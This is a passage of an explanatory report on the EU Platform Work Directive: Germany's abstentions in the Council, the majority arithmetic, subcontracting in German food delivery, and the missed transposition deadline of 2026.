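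That is a good reason to avoid writing the same duty into three laws, but a weaker one for doing nothing about unreasonable targets or consultation, which neither existing law was designed to address. Aloisi and De Stefano also cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved their jobs without losing the productivity gains from new technology. Three firms are too few to settle the matter, but the result counts against the idea that consultation must slow companies down.

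In July 2026 the Commission opened a second round of consultation on the Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among five areas for possible action (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). Parliament's research service noted that month that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five (EPRS, 2026). By the end of November the plan included a chapter on algorithmic management, and Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped her colleagues would adopt the proposal in early December.

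## Why Germany abstained and what followed

When Heil signed the open letter in November 2021, he was a minister in the SPD's outgoing coalition with the conservative CDU/CSU. On 8 December the SPD formed a new coalition with the Greens and the liberal FDP, and the Commission proposed the directive the next day. Heil remained labour minister and was responsible for the directive, but ministers vote in the Council on behalf of their government, and the new coalition never agreed on a position.

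German coalitions usually abstain when their parties disagree, a habit known in Brussels as the "German vote". Table.Briefings' *German Vote* (2024) lists the EU's supply chain directive and its regulation on forced labour as other laws on which the three parties abstained because they had no common position. They reached agreement at the last minute on packaging rules and emission limits for trucks.

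Under qualified majority voting, abstaining has the same effect as voting against. A law needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, and these must represent at least 65% of the EU's total population, including that of states that abstain. Germany has almost 19% of the population, so when it abstains, the 65% must come from the remaining 81%. Other states with a little over 16% can then block the law, and France alone has about 15%.

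### Who stood in the way of a German yes

When the labour ministers met on 11 March 2024, Heil indicated that Germany would have to abstain because the FDP, the liberal party of finance minister Christian Lindner, did not support the text, according to Agence Europe's *Member States’ employment and social affairs ministers finally agree on Platform Work*. His ministry had been more guarded in January, when a spokesperson said in Brave New Europe's *Permanently on the fence* that talks within the government were continuing and that the ministry was "committed to an ambitious directive".

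Table.Briefings' *Bogus self-employment* (2024) reports that Johannes Vogel, the FDP's deputy leader, called the planned rules an "attack on all self-employed people in Europe". Denis Neumann, a platform work researcher who strongly disagreed with the party, told Brave New Europe that FDP politicians feared the directive would largely end traditional solo self-employment and deprive highly skilled IT consultants of their livelihoods.

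Vogel's phrase is much too broad. The directive covers only people who work through platforms, so it does not apply to a consultant who finds her own clients. The worry makes more sense for freelancers on online marketplaces, some of which monitor hours and rank people by their ratings. A consultant on such a marketplace might not want to be an employee, and clients might avoid her if they thought a court could make her one. Even then, the marketplace could rebut the presumption of employment.

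The FDP's objection also weakened somewhat in early 2024, when the negotiators left the details of the presumption to national law. Germany could then set criteria that did not cover IT consultants.

*Illusion of substance* (Philipp 2024) reports that the SPD and the Greens both welcomed the directive. Philipp works for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the SPD, so one would expect him to blame the FDP. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who helped negotiate the directive for the European Parliament, blamed the SPD instead. She told Brave New Europe in January 2024 that the SPD had vetoed German participation because it wanted no EU rules on workers' rights, and that SPD colleagues in the Parliament had told her so. She believed that only Chancellor Olaf Scholz could have got around the veto and that he had chosen not to.

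Most of the evidence suggests that the FDP caused the abstention. The Social Democrats in the European Parliament and Neumann both blamed the party. According to Brave New Europe, Handelsblatt reported in February that the FDP was blocking a German position. Van Sparrentak accused "Macron and the German liberals" that month. Her earlier remark was still partly fair, because the coalition did reach last-minute deals on trucks and packaging. Perhaps the SPD could have traded something for a yes on platform work, but Scholz would have had to make this a priority, and Heil could not do that alone.

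### The votes

Germany had already abstained on platform work in December 2022, when the Czech presidency first put a text to the vote. The Council's later decisions were as follows.

| Date | Who met | States that did not support the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2023 | Labour ministers | Germany, Spain, Greece, Estonia, Latvia | Agreement on a negotiating position |
| 22 December 2023 | Ambassadors | Twelve opponents, with Germany expected to abstain | No formal vote |
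| 16 February 2024 | Ambassadors | Germany, France, Greece, Estonia | No qualified majority |
| 11 March 2024 | Labour ministers | Germany, France | Agreement on the final text |
| 14 October 2024 | Environment ministers | Germany | Adoption |

In June 2023 all five states abstained and nobody voted against, according to the IOE, an international employers' organisation. Agence Europe reported that Spain found the text too weak, Greece thought it went too far, and Germany had no position. Estonia later explained in the Council of the EU's *Written comments (07.07.23) from the Estonian delegation on document ST 10758/23* (2023) that it had wanted a presumption of employment less likely to classify genuinely self-employed people as employees.

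Together the five represented about 32% of the EU's population, which left the supporters with roughly 68%. If France had joined the five, support would have dropped to about 53%. Table.Briefings' *Platform work* (2023) describes France's yes vote, which was uncertain until the end, as the only way to a qualified majority. Many governments that voted in favour mainly wanted to start negotiating with the Parliament.

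Those negotiations produced a deal in December 2023, under the Spanish presidency, but it collapsed within days. Henning reports in *Member states torpedo workers’ rights* that twelve countries announced they would oppose it because it had moved too far from the Council's June position, so the ambassadors did not hold a formal vote. Germany kept silent, which others took as a sign that it would abstain again.

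A German yes might not have been enough to save that deal. Twelve states opposed it, leaving at most fifteen in favour, the minimum needed to pass it. But Germany's abstention gave France more weight. People involved in the talks told Henning that the French vote would be decisive, partly because Germany would abstain. In January the Belgian presidency rewrote the presumption to try to win France over, and dropped the EU-wide criteria. A government that wanted strong rules for platform workers could have resisted this, but Heil's ministry, which said it wanted such rules, had no vote to bargain with.

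### Greece and Estonia decide

The Belgian presidency reached a new deal with the Parliament on 8 February 2024, and the ambassadors considered it on 16 February. Blocking it required states with more than 35% of the EU's population. Germany and France together held 33.8%, and Greece (about 2.3%) and Estonia (about 0.3%) brought the total to roughly 36.4%. The deal failed because the other 23 states held only 63.6%.

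The EU treaties also require at least four states for a blocking minority, so that three large countries cannot stop a law by themselves. The four on 16 February were therefore only just enough:

- If only Greece had switched, the remaining opponents would have held about 34.1%, which is too little.
- If only Estonia had switched, the remaining opponents would still have held about 36.1%. But they would have been three states instead of four, so the directive would have passed all the same.

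Ludovic Voet of the ETUC said that day that "we were one country close", and he was right. Germany could also have been that country, as its yes would have raised support to about 82%.

On 11 March Greece and Estonia changed sides. The Greek minister spoke of "a spirit of compromise" but remained worried about tourism, which employs many platform workers. Pierre-Yves Dermagne, the Belgian minister who chaired the talks, called the Greek decision a last-minute surprise. Philipp wrote that nobody knew what concessions had changed their minds, whereas Table.Briefings' *Platform work* (2024) reported that there had been no side deals. Only Germany and France, with 33.8% of the EU population, still withheld their support, so the directive had its majority.

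Press accounts differ on how France voted. Brave New Europe reports that France intended to vote against in February, but Taxi Times' *Plattform-Richtlinie scheitert an Deutschland, Frankreich, Griechenland und Estland* reports that it abstained. For March, Table.Briefings reports a vote against, while Agence Europe's *Following final green light from European Parliament, EU Council will vote in* (2024) reports an abstention. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2024) for 11 March record only that the Council agreed to the text, without a breakdown by country. The discrepancy does not affect the result, because France's 15% did not count in favour either way.

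France's representative asked for a clear presumption that would not apply automatically to all platform work, and offered to support the directive if the Council attached a declaration on this point. Germany, whose vote carried more weight, made no public demands. Spain supported the text but complained in the minutes that the presumption was now "weak and unambitious" and might differ from one country to the next.

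The European Parliament approved the directive in April 2024, according to heise online's *Against bogus self-employment*, and in September its members did not use a last chance to reopen the text. Environment ministers held the final vote in Luxembourg on 14 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2024). Ministers often approve laws outside their own field once the content is settled. France now voted yes. Only Germany abstained, again because its governing coalition had not reached an agreement, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts directive on digital platform workers* (2024).

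After the February 2024 deal, Germany's abstention delayed the directive by less than a month. It probably did more harm earlier, while negotiators were still deciding what the presumption should look like. Philipp also saw damage to Germany's reputation, because other governments treat an abstention as a rejection and had now learned that they could pass laws without Germany and France.

### Would the directive change much in Germany?

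Labour lawyers and industry experts told Table.Briefings in March 2024 that the directive would change hardly anything for employees in Germany. They had good reason to think so, because German courts already looked beyond what a contract called a worker, as they had in the crowdworker case. Brave New Europe noted that Germany was also one of the few European countries where almost all food couriers and ride-hailing drivers were already employees. Lieferando, the largest food delivery platform, employed its riders and publicly supported employment status in the directive.

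A reversed burden of proof could still matter a great deal for self-employed people who do small tasks online. And in food delivery, the conditions on which the lawyers had based their prediction were changing. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates platforms' working conditions, described a shift in German delivery from direct employment to subcontracting. *The Regulatory Implications of Subcontracting Practices*, which draws on Fairwork's reports, finds that subcontracting has gradually become the dominant model in German ride-hailing and in food and grocery delivery.

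### Employees of the wrong company

When a platform uses a subcontractor, the customer still orders through the platform's app, but the courier has a contract with a smaller firm, which is supposed to pay her. If that firm pays her less than the minimum wage, the presumption of employment doesn't help her, because nobody disputes that she is an employee. Her problem is that her employer may have little money or may have disappeared by the time she sues.

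The public broadcaster rbb investigated such subcontractors working for Uber Eats, Lieferando and Wolt. It found wages far below the legal minimum and front men who concealed who was responsible, according to Politikexpress' *Deutschland verfehlt EU-Frist für besseren Schutz von Lieferfahrern* (2026), which carries the broadcaster's release. The platforms replied that their contracts require subcontractors to obey the law and that they punish breaches, if necessary by ending the contract. Those penalties are some deterrent, but they don't get couriers their unpaid wages. Fairwork adds that many of these couriers have no contract to consult, find it hard to challenge decisions that cost them income, and are in practice shut out of works councils.

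In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) describe subcontracting as the structural problem of German food delivery and think a ban on it would be "really helpful". The directive covers subcontracting only briefly. Article 3 requires member states to take appropriate measures so that people who work through an intermediary have the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly, but it lets member states choose the measures.

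A direct employment requirement would oblige platforms to hire couriers themselves. It is modelled on a meat industry law that Heil pushed through as minister, which since 2021 has barred slaughterhouses from using subcontractors for their core work. Delivery is harder to inspect because couriers are spread across a city, while slaughterhouse workers are in one building. A ban on subcontracting would also hurt subcontractors that pay their staff properly. Without an effective presumption of employment, it might lead some platforms to go back to self-employed couriers. The two rules work much better together, because the presumption makes it harder to treat couriers as self-employed and the direct employment requirement stops platforms from using subcontractors instead.

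On 25 September 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, asked the federal government for a bill to transpose the directive soon and for direct employment of couriers in food and grocery delivery. The non-binding resolution came from Saarland, Lower Saxony and Bremen, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). It also asked the government to examine whether rules from the Parcel Couriers Protection Act, another of Heil's laws, could cover food couriers. That act makes parcel companies liable when their subcontractors fail to pay social insurance contributions. Extending it would be a milder step than a ban on subcontracting, since platforms could keep their subcontractors but would have a reason to choose them carefully.

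Parliament had tightened enforcement in the meantime. A law of November 2025 adds platform delivery to the list of industries at high risk of undeclared work and gives the responsible inspectors more powers. Employers in the industry must also set out working conditions in a paper document with a handwritten signature, which could help couriers who have never seen a contract. But Eurofound points out that the law does not address who is an employee and does not transpose the directive.

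### The missed deadline

The FDP's role in government cannot explain what happened next, because Scholz dismissed Lindner in November 2024, three weeks after the directive's adoption, and the party lost all its Bundestag seats in the February 2025 election. Heil left the ministry in May 2025, when the SPD joined a coalition under the CDU/CSU. His successor, Bärbel Bas, announced in December 2025 that she would examine a direct employment requirement. Alexander Schweitzer took over from her in October 2026. Both are Social Democrats, so Heil's party has run the ministry throughout.

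In late November 2026 the ministry still had no draft bill. It told rbb that internal consultations were under way and a draft would follow "soon", but did not answer questions about the timetable. Once there is a draft, associations comment on it and the cabinet has to approve it before parliament debates it. Pascal Meiser, a Left party member of the Bundestag's labour committee, could not imagine parliament finishing even by the end of the year. He accused the government of knowingly failing to help couriers, most of whom are migrants. The Lieferando Workers Collective, a group organised by couriers, warned that without a direct employment rule and consistent transposition, legal courier jobs would disappear altogether.

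The delay does not show that the ministry opposes direct employment. In September it was examining all available measures on subcontractors, including a ban, which would need careful drafting to survive in court. But the ministry could have transposed the directive first and dealt with subcontractors in a second bill. Because it combined the two, freelancers on online marketplaces are also waiting for a decision about food delivery.

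Most other governments were also late. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. About half of the remaining states were debating legislation, and France was still drafting its own.

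Haász adds that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had transposed parts of the directive. Surprisingly, two of the four states that met the deadline, Estonia and Lithuania, had opposed the deal of December 2023, and Estonia had also helped to block the next one. Meeting the deadline does not mean that a state's version of the presumption is strong. Unions fear that some countries will use transposition to weaken their existing labour laws, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

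The Commission would not comment on Germany's case in advance but promised to use the most suitable means of enforcement, which could be informal talks or infringement proceedings. Such proceedings begin with a letter of formal notice, which gives a government two months to reply. If the state still does not act, the Commission can take it to the European Court of Justice and ask for fines. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports that the Commission sent such letters in September 2026 to states that had missed the deadlines for several other directives.

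Any fine would go to the EU, not to couriers. Until Germany passes its implementing law, couriers depend mainly on existing rules, which German courts must now interpret in line with the directive as far as their wording allows. That may help a courier when judges weigh how much control an app has over her. It is much less likely to relieve her of the burden of proof, because judges would need a rule that parliament has not yet written.
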